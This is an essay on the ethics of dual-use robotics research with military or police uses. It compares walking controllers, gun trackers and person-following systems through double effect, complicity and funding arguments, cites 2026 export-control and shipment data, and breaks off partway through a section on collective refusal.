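# The ethics of robotics research with military or coercive uses, and how AI safety researchers have approached it

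## Dual-use robotics and who builds it

Engineers, universities, funders and companies have to decide whether to do work that makes robots more capable when armies, police forces or rulers could use the same robots to hurt or control people. This ethical question extends well beyond weapons research, because a method that helps a four-legged robot climb over rubble to look for survivors can also help a patrol follow someone up a staircase. Philosophers, roboticists and arms-control specialists have argued over such cases, and more recently so have AI safety researchers, who work on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They disagree partly about values and partly about facts, such as how often civilian research ends up in military hands.

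### What the terms mean

Technology of this kind is usually called dual-use. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti and the arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin (2026) write that the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. The term now has two senses. In the narrow sense, common among export-control officials, a technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. In the broad sense, it is dual-use if it has a good intended use and a harmful one that its developers did not intend.

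The narrow and broad senses of "dual use" cover different cases. If a prison buys a delivery robot and fits it with a pepper-spray dispenser, that is dual use only in the broad sense, because no army is involved. When an army sends a robot to defuse a roadside bomb, the use is military, but few people would call it a harm.

China's new export controls on legged robots are a detailed example of the narrow sense. From 29 December 2026, exporters in China will need a licence to sell some of these robots abroad. The commerce ministry's stated reason, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that the controlled items can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) lists the thresholds, any one of which brings a robot under the rules, including a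 weight of 80 kg with the battery, stable operation at 55°C or at −30°C, a top speed of 20 km/h, a range of 15 km and a 60 cm jump. These figures describe a machine that can travel far in bad conditions, which is as useful to a mountain rescue team as to an infantry platoon, and none of them concerns weapons. The hardware rule excludes most two-legged robots, while the rules on software and know-how apply to legged robots of every type, with an exemption for motion control in basic research.

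A general-purpose robot can be taught many physical tasks, unlike a robot built for a single job, such as a welding arm that repeats the same weld. Humanoids get most of the attention, but robot dogs and two-armed machines on wheels can also be general-purpose. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or drone. Much of it now consists of vision-language-action models, which are trained networks that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements.

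An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can contain very little AI, as with a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on. An armed humanoid that a soldier controls remotely does not meet the definition. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, most recently in Geneva in 2026.

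Coercive use means the use of robots outside war by police, prisons, border forces or rulers to threaten, watch, restrain or hurt people. Weaponisation means adding a weapon to a robot that was not designed to carry one.

### From a paper to an armed drone

Small four-rotor drones show how robotics research is put to military or coercive use, because their parts are sold openly and much of their software is public.

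It starts with a published method. A quadrotor is unstable, and without constant correction it tips over almost at once. Control engineers worked out how to hold it steady: measure how fast the aircraft is rotating, subtract that from the rotation the pilot has asked for, and adjust the motors according to the error *e* that remains. The standard correction is

$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$

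so the motors respond to the present error, to its accumulated total and to how fast it is changing. The three constants set the weight of each. Someone who has only this formula is still a long way from flying anything.

Programmers then turn the method into a software package. Betaflight, a free flight-control program popular with drone-racing hobbyists, runs a loop of this kind thousands of times a second on a small circuit board, and people can install it without knowing control theory. A builder then assembles the platform from a frame, four motors, a battery, a radio and a camera. At this stage the aircraft is a toy or a film-maker's tool. The payload determines whether it becomes a weapon, since the same frame can lift a better camera or an explosive charge. Finally, an operator has to learn to fly it, and an organisation tells the operator where to go. Righetti and Boulanin note that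 Ukrainian drone makers have followed this route using Betaflight.

Autonomy can be added to a drone late and in small amounts. Vision software that keeps a target in the frame and steers towards it lets the pilot release the controls for the last few seconds of flight. The drone is not yet an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still picked the target. It becomes one when the software selects the target from the vehicles in view.

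Research takes less effort to misuse as it gets closer to a finished product. Righetti and Boulanin compare a theoretical paper with a mature software package, which is far closer to being "misuse ready". They also consider drone flight software riskier than an open-source surgical robot, because someone could use it to cause harm more directly and on a larger scale. The form of release matters too, since even an expert may be unable to use code without tests or documentation. They expect trained models to make misuse easier, because a model that works across many robot bodies and sensors leaves less engineering for the next user.

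They also contrast robotics with the fields that officials first described as dual use. Only a few well-resourced actors, mostly states, can make a nuclear or biological weapon, whereas any motivated person can build a crude mobile weapon from open designs, free software and shop-bought parts. That seems right for a single drone but less obviously so for a fleet, which takes factories, trained crews and a steady supply of munitions, none of which a research paper provides.

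### ROS, the software that many robots share

Betaflight is software for flying small drones. The nearest equivalent for robots in general is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which researchers in most branches of robotics use. Despite its name, ROS is a software layer that runs on top of an operating system, usually Linux.

A robot's software normally consists of many small programs, which ROS users call nodes. One node reads the camera, another estimates where the robot is, another plans a route and another drives the wheels or legs. ROS gives them a common way to pass messages. The camera node publishes its images on a named channel, called a "topic", and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them. An engineer can therefore replace the camera or the route planner without rewriting everything else. Volunteers, universities and companies have built free ROS packages for mapping,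 navigation, arm control and simulation, so a doctoral student who wants to study grasping can use existing software for the rest of the robot.

The core licences let anyone use the code for any purpose, and a military offshoot called ROS-M already exists. This makes it hard to trace what any one contributor's work is used for. Someone who improves a mapping package slightly improves every robot that runs it, including hospital trolleys and unmanned ground vehicles, and will probably never learn which robots those are. Stan reports that China's new rules also cover this kind of software, including operating systems for legged robots, simulators, and systems that collect data and train models.

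### Who does the work

Universities do much of the basic research on walking, grasping and navigation, and they publish most of it. Companies turn the results into products. Defence ministries run their own laboratories and pay for work elsewhere.

These groups overlap. Boston Dynamics began as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built its four-legged BigDog with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and now forbids customers to weaponise its general-purpose robots. A few firms, such as the maker of the Phantom humanoid, seek military buyers. Universities are also large customers. Unitree, a Hangzhou company that started with robot dogs, sells its G1 humanoid mainly to small research, teaching and entertainment users, at a list price of $13,500, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). When a laboratory releases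 a better walking controller for the G1, any other G1 owner can try it.

### How many robots there are

Humanoid robots were rare until very recently. The research firm Omdia estimates that a little over 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, estimates that more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter.

Chinese companies made 95% of the nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and about 78% of the total went to Chinese customers, according to data from the market researcher IDC summarised in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The average price fell within a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000, and Unitree's cheapest model lists at $4,900. The American makers Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer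 in 2025.

There is some reason to doubt these counts. For the same half-year, Counterpoint Research (2026) reported just over 22,000 robots worldwide, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gave about 19,100. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cited a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone, which exceeds Counterpoint's worldwide count for nine months. Estimates also differ widely for a single company. IDC credits Unitree with roughly 5,000 humanoids in the half-year, and Counterpoint credits it with over 7,000. Many of the numbers are reported by the companies themselves, and analysts may also define humanoids differently. The analysts do agree that China dominates and that growth is very fast.

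Counterpoint's figures by maker look like this. All six companies are Chinese.

| Maker | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Share of third-quarter shipments | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT | about 9,700 | 28.8% | Shows, visitor guidance, some factory lines |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 26.1% | Research, teaching, entertainment |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5.0% | Pharmacies and shops |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 | 19.8% | Car and electronics factories, reception work |
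| Leju | 650 | outside the top five | Collecting training data |
| Booster | outside the top five | 5.3% | Developers, education, robot competitions |

UBTECH's increase stands out because its fifth of third-quarter shipments comes to more than 3,000 robots, about three times what the company shipped in the previous six months.

These numbers are still small compared with those for drones, which Ukraine alone makes by the million each year, but forecasters expect humanoid shipments to grow. In April 2026 IDC (2026) predicted 510,000 a year by 2030, and by September it had raised the figure to 750,000. Investors have meanwhile grown more cautious. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin that funding for the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October.

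### What the robots can and cannot do

How buyers use the robots is an indirect guide to what the robots can do, though probably a better one than the makers' videos. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and "data production", in which robots carry out tasks so that engineers can train models on the recordings. Service and guidance work took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. In IDC's own breakdown, the combined share for research, shows and data collection fell from 83.8% of shipments in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026.

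Humanoid robots can walk, dance, greet visitors and show them around, and they can do some useful work in places that engineers have prepared for them. Galbot's robots routinely work in Chinese pharmacies, and AGIBOT has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. But factory and warehouse use remains mostly experimental, Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said in December 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The robots' weakness is that they don't generalise well. Counterpoint Research considers vision-language-action models poor at learning and reasoning about how physical things behave, and developers are now combining them with "world models", which predict what will happen next over a long task.

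None of the uses in these breakdowns resembles patrolling a hostile street or restraining a person who fights back. Four-legged robots are probably closer to being useful to militaries, because they handle rough ground and heavy loads better, which may be why the Chinese hardware controls cover them but not most humanoids. Judgments about robotics research today are therefore largely about machines that do not exist yet.

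### The positions in the debate

Some roboticists refuse all military and police work because they believe that whoever builds a tool for killing or repression shares responsibility for its use. Others think that democracies need military robots to defend themselves, and that researchers who abstain leave the work to worse governments. Many companies and researchers favour building robots for civilian use and limiting what buyers may do with them through contracts, licences and law. Still others argue that general-purpose robots are dangerous whether armed or not, because a ruler who has enough of them no longer depends on soldiers and police who might disobey. Some AI safety researchers consider robotics secondary to AI software, where they think the risks are greatest and a researcher's effort matters most.

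## How building a general-purpose robot differs from building a weapon

Most people would say that someone who designs a gun bears more responsibility for harm than someone who teaches a robot to climb stairs. The reason is not entirely obvious, because the robot could also carry a gun. Possible differences include the maker's intention, the purpose of the design, how easily the maker can foresee harm, how many other people must act before the harm happens, how much good the work does, and whether the maker could leave the harmful part out.

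Two imaginary projects make these features easier to test. In one, an engineer writes a walking controller for a four-legged delivery robot. The software reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body many times a second and works out how hard each motor should push to keep the robot moving without falling. In the other, an engineer writes a target tracker for a motorised gun mount. Once a soldier has picked out a target on the screen, the software estimates its position **p** and velocity **v** from the camera images and points the gun at

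$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}t$

where *t* is the time the bullet needs to get there. If a person is running across the line of fire at 5 metres a second and the bullet takes a third of a second, the gun has to point about 1.7 metres ahead. The soldier chooses the target and fires, so this is a weapon but not an autonomous weapon.

### What the maker intends

An engineer writing a delivery robot's controller intends it to move parcels, whereas one writing a weapon's tracker intends its bullets to hit. The best-known account of why this difference in intention matters is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that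 end. Thomas Aquinas used an early version to explain how someone could kill an attacker in self-defence without intending the death.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke sets out the four conditions of the doctrine of double effect in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). The act must be good or at least neutral. The agent must not intend the bad effect. The good effect must come directly from the act, not from the bad effect, and it must be good enough to compensate for the bad one. In Uniacke's example, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves away from oncoming traffic and a group of children, towards a single pedestrian. The swerve would still have achieved its aim if the pedestrian had escaped, so the driver did not intend to hit anyone.

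The controller passes this test easily, because its developer loses nothing if nobody ever puts a gun on a delivery robot. The tracker's developer may also aim only to protect soldiers, who would be just as safe if the enemy stayed at home. Once the shooting starts, though, the gun protects them by hitting people, so the harm is the means. That doesn't prove that building the tracker is wrong. The doctrine only rules out intending what it is wrong to intend, and many people who accept it think that soldiers may deliberately kill enemy soldiers in a just war. For them, the doctrine matters mainly because the gun might hit bystanders.

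Some writers treat dual use as a straightforward case of double effect, as Briggle does in *Double Effect and Dual Use* (2005). Uniacke thinks the doctrine fits dual use poorly. In the example of a driver who can see that a pedestrian will almost certainly get hurt, the harm doesn't depend on anyone else's actions. A researcher often can't estimate the chance of misuse, and the harm depends on what someone else decides to do. Uniacke also corrects the common misreading that the doctrine excuses people from unintended harm. Under the doctrine, they still have to account for that harm, and they must get the good effect without the bad one if they can.

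Intention is a weak basis for the distinction, partly because people describe their own aims generously. John Forge, a philosopher of science at Sydney University, recounts in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) that Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47, said in 2006 that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it "to protect the interests of my country". Chappell argues in *What have I done?* (2013) that our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing something determines what a person intentionally did, which limits such redescription. On this view, the tracker's author cannot claim to have merely solved a geometry problem. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would say that none of this bears on whether the work was right.

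### The purpose of the design

Forge relies more on what an object is for than on what its designer intends. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he distinguishes three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose is what the designer made the object to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when a soldier stops a riot by pointing the rifle at the rioters. A secondary purpose is unrelated to the primary one, as when someone puts a flower in the barrel to decorate a barrack room.

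The tracker's primary purpose is to aim a gun, and any deterrence derives from that. The controller's primary purpose is to make a robot walk. When someone mounts a gun on the delivery robot, the controller still does exactly what its author designed it to do, which is to carry a load over rough ground. This makes the armed use hard to call a secondary purpose, as holding a flower is for a rifle barrel. Primary purpose is enough to distinguish a rifle from a vase, but it is less useful for classifying a general-purpose robot, whose appeal is that the buyer decides what it is for.

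Forge bases his case against weapons design on what he calls the means principle: nobody should knowingly equip others to do harm unless that harm would be justified. This makes designers responsible for supplying a means to kill, though not for every killing. German death squads in the Soviet Union used a carbine that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898, but Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for the massacres. He does hold a designer responsible for individual deaths if there was reason to expect that the weapon would be used in that conflict.

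Forge thinks that weapons research can hardly ever meet the principle's demand for justification, because a design outlasts the emergency that prompted it. Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, but tanks of the same design helped put down the East German uprising of 1953. Working only on defensive or precise weapons does not solve the problem. Forge points out that a guided bomb lets a pilot destroy a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, but works equally well for a pilot who wants to hit the hospital.

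That argument also applies to the controller, which makes it harder to draw a clear line between general-purpose robots and weapons. Published code lasts as long as a blueprint and is easier to copy. But most people who copy the controller will probably use it for harmless tasks such as moving objects.

Forge's definition of dual use in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009) takes account of this sort of likelihood. An item is dual-use if weapons were not its primary purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. The tracker is therefore not dual-use, since Forge excludes the components of purpose-built weapons. The controller may be dual-use in one place and not in another. If militias in a region have started bolting guns to robot dogs, a controller that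 was harmless there last year may now count as dual-use. Forge also classes all weapons innovation as bad, even when a friendly state does it for defence, but he admits that he assumes this without arguing for it in the paper. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept his account of purpose without accepting his conclusion. Jai Galliott, his opponent in the 2021 debate, agrees that designers are responsible for the uses they could foresee, but thinks this gives them a reason to stay involved and build limits into weapons.

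### Foresight and other people's choices

In his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid, Forge rejects the view that people are responsible only for what they intend. He argues that scientists are also responsible for what they foresee and what they should have foreseen, because their work affects other people so deeply. He compares them to a railway guard, who is to blame if a carriage door stays open, while a passenger who didn't notice it is not. Forge concedes that nobody could have predicted every application of Newton's theory of gravity. But funding proposals routinely list a project's useful applications, so he sees no reason why applicants couldn't look for the harmful ones too.

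Whoever writes the tracker knows that the gun may kill someone. In civilian work, how easily a researcher can foresee harm depends on the project. Righetti and Boulanin think it is easy to foresee that someone could use freely available code for steering by camera to spy on people or attack them with drones, and harder to foresee the uses of more abstract research. The walking controller probably falls between the two. Boston Dynamics already forbids its customers to arm its robots, so people in the field can foresee that someone might arm a robot, but not who will do it or how often.

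The controller's author is perhaps only one or two choices further from the harm than the tracker's author. For the tracker to kill someone, an army has to buy it, a commander has to deploy it, and a soldier has to pick a target and fire. With the controller, someone also has to buy a robot and fit a gun to it. The more important difference is that this person is turning a delivery robot to a new use, while everyone who handles the tracker is using it as its author expected.

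Philosophers disagree about how much another person's free choice relieves a helper of responsibility. Uniacke suggests that people are accountable for someone else's harmful act if they could reasonably foresee it and supplied the means or the opportunity. Her example is a bartender who takes care but knows that one day a customer will drink too much and drive. She contrasts this with someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a family is hiding, knowing that they will hurt a hostage in revenge. The refusal does not give the Gestapo the means or the opportunity to hurt the hostage. Someone who meets both conditions has a stronger duty than a stranger to try to prevent the harm, although Uniacke does not think the duty is absolute.

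Another account of complicity, from Catholic moral theology, distinguishes formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which the helper only contributes to the act. It holds that formal cooperation is always wrong, while material cooperation can be acceptable if the helper has a good reason and the contribution is remote enough. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that someone who knowingly takes part in a group's plan is responsible for what the group does, even if that person's part made no difference, as with a single bomber crew in the 1945 bombing of Dresden.

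Under these accounts, the two engineers bear different responsibility. If an army uses the gun in an unjust war and the tracker's author shares the army's aim, the author cooperates formally. Kutz would probably hold the author responsible even if a colleague would otherwise have written the same code, because the author took part in a plan to field the weapon. The controller's author joined no such plan and cooperates at most materially, so the work would normally be permissible under both accounts. That could change if an army bought the robots and the author agreed to tune the controller for them. Uniacke's account is the strictest for civilian researchers because it can apply to the controller's author without any shared aim or plan, once a particular misuse becomes reasonably foreseeable.

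### The benefit, and whether the harmful part comes off

A good walking controller can help many people because other engineers can reuse it in machines that inspect tunnels or search collapsed buildings. Forge applies an unusually strict test to such benefits, holding that a civilian use can offset a harmful one only if it prevents harm. He follows the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom morality requires people not to harm others but only encourages them to do good, because a person can avoid harming anyone but cannot help everyone. Delivering medicine to someone who can't leave home would count under this test, but delivering trainers would not.

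For research with a known bad use, Forge suggests a thought experiment: treat the bad use as if it were the main object of the project, and then ask whether the good use is reason enough not to abandon it. Few consumer robotics projects would survive that. Most people give some weight to convenience and to knowledge for its own sake, and I suspect that few engineers would accept a rule that gives them none. (Formal methods of weighing benefits against risks come later.)

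Even under Forge's strict rule, the civilian project does not always offer the greater benefit. If the gun mount shoots down drones that are attacking a city, the tracker may prevent far more harm than faster parcel delivery could. Benefit counts in the controller's favour here only because of the word "civilian".

A general-purpose robot's controller has no harmful part that its maker could leave out. The ability to get a parcel up a staircase is the same ability that gets a gun up it. Even whatever helps the robot absorb recoil has to stay, because a delivery robot needs it to remain upright when a pedestrian bumps into it. Righetti and Boulanin suggest releasing versions with reduced functions, or adding safeguards such as software that stops a machine from working outside a permitted area. These measures can restrict a finished robot, but they are much less effective for source code that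 a competent user can edit. The harmful part of a weapon's tracker is easier to remove. Without the calculation that aims ahead of the target, the tracker could be used to keep a camera on a footballer.

### A system that follows people

A third project is harder to classify. Suppose a company sells mountain rescue teams a system that lets a drone or robot dog lock on to a person and stay close. The robot might follow a man with dementia who keeps walking away from rescuers, and find him again when he comes out from behind trees. Like the gun tracker, the system estimates the person's position and velocity, but it uses the estimate to keep a safe distance rather than to aim ahead of a target.

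The rescue system's maker has good intentions, and the system passes Uniacke's test because the company would be no worse off if no police force ever bought it. The system also prevents harm, so even Forge would count the benefit. But its primary purpose is to follow a person who is moving away and may not want to be followed, which is exactly what a border patrol would want it to do. The maker can hardly fail to foresee such a customer. Nobody would have to modify the system to use it in a manhunt instead of a rescue, because the only difference may be who buys it.

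This system is therefore closer to the gun tracker than to the walking controller in purpose, foresight and the role of other people's choices. I don't think that makes it wrong to build, but on Uniacke's account it gives the maker an unusually strong duty to prevent misuse. The maker could design the system to follow only people who wear a beacon, which would suit a patient whose family had prepared for this but would be useless for most lost hikers. The system could also flash and make a noise while following, which would help a rescue and prevent covert surveillance. Each restriction would still leave some coercive uses possible, and the noise may not deter police who want to intimidate people.

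### Is the difference only one of degree?

The rescue system supports a more general argument that no real boundary separates building robots from building weapons, because methods, data and people keep moving between the two. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) makes a version of this argument from inside STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders. The swarms are meant to show a human operator what is happening in places people can't safely reach. Longo argues that data, algorithms and categories migrate between civil and military uses, so limits on what the system may be used for have to be built into its architecture and governance from the start.

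Longo also describes how this can happen without anyone deciding to militarise anything. A designer makes a screen that ranks some alerts above others. The organisation using it writes procedures and trains staff around those alerts, and after a few years the designer's choice has become the normal way to work. In the person-following system, for instance, a label that once meant "person who may need help" could end up in another agency's software as "person to watch". Engineers also change jobs, and someone who learned to track lost hikers can do much the same work for a border contractor.

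In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues consider the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI unusually small. They say that researchers often don't know that their work may shape combat. Their list of military systems with AI features ranges from Russian attack drones to an Indian border-defence robot.

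All this is persuasive against a roboticist who says that civilian work carries no responsibility, but much less so as a claim that the two kinds of work are morally the same, because they can differ greatly in degree. The gun tracker exists to aim a weapon, its author knows that, and no one needs to adapt it. Longo's report is also a selective review of the literature, so it explains how migration can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

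### When the robot might be worse than the weapon

Some considerations suggest that a weapon can be safer to work on than a general-purpose robot. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons, including those that use AI. A gun tracker will usually have a military customer that tests it and commanders who answer for its use. Righetti and Boulanin observe that robotics in general has no specific regulation and little guidance of the kind that nuclear and biological research have. An engineer can put a walking controller online, and a militia can download it the same day. If general-purpose robots also let rulers replace soldiers who might disobey, the civilian project could do more harm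 than the weapon.

But arms law is weaker than this argument assumes. States review their own weapons, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Pentagon directive doesn't define how "substantial" a change to an AI model must be before the weapon needs another review. General-purpose robots also now face some controls. China's new licensing rules cover software for legged robots, although the exemption for basic research might well include the walking controller.

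Another problem is that Article 36 concerns war. If the army buys the gun mount, its lawyers may have to review it, but Article 36 places no such duty on a police force that buys the same mount for a prison wall. Police may even use some things that soldiers may not, such as Galliott's example of tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans in warfare but allows in law enforcement. The gap in the law is therefore partly due to the different rules for war and policing, and it affects some weapons as well as general-purpose robots.

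The reversal also depends on judging work by its likely results. For Forge, or for anyone who thinks a helper is guilty because they share the killer's aim, the tracker remains the worse project however carefully an army supervises it. Even in terms of results, the argument seems stronger for the rescue system than for the walking controller. A company that sells a ready-made system for following people to any police force that asks for it could plausibly do more harm than an engineer who improves one closely supervised air-defence gun.

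### Defining a weapon by how it behaves

Intention and purpose leave many doubtful cases, so it might be better to look at what a system does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose this for AI-powered autonomous weapons because they find existing definitions either too broad or too narrow. The American definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human help, which excludes almost everything armies now use.

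Their alternative would apply extra oversight to military AI systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and the machine learning must bring risks particular to AI, such as mistaking targets or performing badly in unfamiliar places. For example, a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Second, at least one ability that depends on machine learning must contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about using lethal force, whether or not a human supervises. The criteria exclude weapons like the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals in a simple and predictable way. They include software that only advises commanders on whom to strike, even though it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

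The gun tracker meets the criteria if it uses a neural network to follow its target and steers the gun by itself. If it instead uses an older method that matches patches of the image from one frame to the next, it probably doesn't meet them, even though the gun is just as dangerous. The walking controller doesn't meet them, even on an army's armed robot, as long as a person aims the gun, because walking does not contribute to the decision to shoot. The rescue system would meet them if an army used it to help choose whom to fire on.

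The proposal gives regulators a workable way to sort finished military systems, which is its purpose. It is less useful to researchers, who usually have to decide whether to pursue a project before a finished system exists. They could still borrow the second criterion and ask whether their work would help a machine decide whom to use force against. That test would rule out the gun tracker, and the rescue company ought to think hard about it. It would not rule out the walking controller or any other advance that makes an armed robot more mobile without helping it choose a target. Because the criteria cover only military systems and lethal force, a police force could also use the rescue system to hunt down protesters without meeting either criterion.

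## The case for refusing military and police work

Some roboticists judge projects by customer rather than by intention, purpose or behaviour, and refuse to work for armies or police forces or to take their money. Some want no part in harm they can foresee, and some worry that military funders will end up deciding what the field studies. Others hope that a group refusing together can stop a project that one person could not, or distrust the particular police forces that would get the robots. These reasons rule out different work, so a researcher can accept one and still take a grant that another would forbid.

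### Complicity in foreseeable harm

When American Predator and Reaper drones were flying over Afghanistan, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow called on engineers to stop working on military robots. Lab Online's *Call to boycott killer robots* (2012) quotes his central claim that the ethics of such work "cannot be entirely divorced from the ethics of the ends" the robots serve. Sparrow thought the invasions and occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan were immoral. On that view, an engineer who improved the drones was helping to kill people in unjust wars. Sparrow added that robots make wars easier to start, because governments expect no casualties on their own side.

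This is a case against supplying particular armies at a particular time, and Sparrow limited it to "the current period". An engineer who believed the war in Afghanistan was just could accept his reasoning about complicity and keep working.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers adopted a broader rule. According to Trinity News, when he finished his doctorate in the late 1970s, the only funding open to him was for smart cruise missiles. He turned it down, waited for civilian money, and has refused all military funding since, however benign the project. Complicity explains his first decision better than it explains the rule, since a grant for a bomb-disposal robot, for example, would probably save lives. The practical advantage of a blanket rule is that researchers who follow it don't have to predict where each project will lead.

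Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), two researchers at the Quebec AI institute Mila, extend the argument to people who don't work on weapons. In *The implicated scientist*, they borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from an injustice without committing or controlling it. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because armies have funded AI research since the 1960s, technology companies now work closely with both armies and arms makers, and researchers gain grants, salaries and status from the arrangement. They urge researchers to refuse military collaborations when they can, and to seek funding from civilian agencies, professional societies, foundations or crowdfunding.

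Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say that implication is not guilt. This makes their claim easier to accept but less useful for choosing between projects, because a researcher who writes a walking controller is implicated along with one who writes a gun tracker. So is a researcher who has never taken military money but whose published code ends up in a drone.

### What funders get for their money

A military grant might be objectionable even if nobody ever uses the results to hurt anyone. Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019) raised this possibility with fellow roboticists in a magazine column, *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get Our Funding*. They compared the scandal over the MIT Media Lab accepting money from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, with the one over Google secretly taking a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer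 vision to analyse drone video. In both cases, some of the people involved felt far enough from the wrongdoing to ignore where the money came from and concentrate on doing good work.

The column gives five reasons to care about the source anyway. Taking bad money can cause a scandal, lead researchers into doing bad things, damage their reputation, influence them, and lend respectability to the funder. Scandal and reputation are mostly matters of self-interest. Bretl and colleagues illustrate influence with a programme they admire, the civilian National Robotics Initiative. Of the pairs of co-authors it funded, 22% were new collaborations. They see no reason why a DARPA grant would not also change who works with whom. They do not conclude that roboticists should always refuse. They think it acceptable, even beneficial, for researchers to lend their good name to a funder whose goals they share,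 but advise thinking twice if its mission includes developing new technology for war.

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) offers some evidence of how the steering works. The researchers assembled 7,187 documents from the US Defense Department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. They were interested in "basic" research, which is supposed to be done without a particular application in mind. The 2024 call for one prestigious fellowship invites "blue sky" ideas but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs, and its aims include training students "for the defense workforce". An army call for work on lidar, the laser ranging that many robots use to navigate, suggests that lidar could help artillery find targets.

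Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" allows academics to think of their work as unconnected with war while they learn to describe problems as the Defense Department would. They also found that Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school defined non-weapons research broadly enough to include an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher, because the university had not built any weapons onto it.

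Calls for proposals show what officials hope to buy, but not what the winning laboratories did or what the same people would have studied with other money, so the size of the effect remains unknown. A roboticist who moves a navigation project from an army grant to a civilian one escapes the army's influence over the research, but may still worry about complicity because the army can download the software.

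### Harm to policed communities

The best-known refusal of police work in robotics is *No Justice, No Robots*, an open letter that Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines and other roboticists wrote during the American protests over police killings of people of colour. About 110 people have signed it, roughly half of them doctoral students. Bretl and Righetti are among the signatories.

They refuse to "facilitate the execution or publication of research" done with state and local police, or with national agencies such as the immigration and border services. They also refuse to "pursue or accept funding for research projects whose express goal" is to develop robots or AI for these agencies. Those who work or study at universities promise to petition their institutions to cut ties with forces that have shown brutality or prejudice.

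The signatories' reason is that they distrust particular institutions. They write that American policing has partly racist origins, including slave patrols, that police in many of their own communities have been brutal, and that these forces have used poor judgment in acquiring and deploying equipment. Police had mostly used chemical agents, vehicles and "less-than-lethal" rounds against the protesters, so the letter is about what they might do with robots later. The people at risk are those police already treat worst, and they have little say in what a department buys.

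The letter is more moderate than its title. It accepts that law enforcement matters and that some researchers do valuable work with local police. Researchers themselves control whether they refuse such work, but the letter argues that laws would protect people better than refusals would. Its first request is that police be required to get the public's informed consent before acquiring robots.

The phrase "express goal" would allow a signatory to build the person-following system for mountain rescuers without breaking the pledge, even if a police force later bought it. But the promise not to facilitate publication goes further than most refusals, and could be read as ruling out reviewing a colleague's paper if the police helped with the research. The letter doesn't mention military funding.

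### Refusing together

An employer can usually replace one engineer who turns down a job, but a large enough group is hard to replace. Sparrow therefore addressed his appeal to the whole robotics community and hoped it would find ways to support members who refused. Researchers tried collective refusal in 2018 against KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university.

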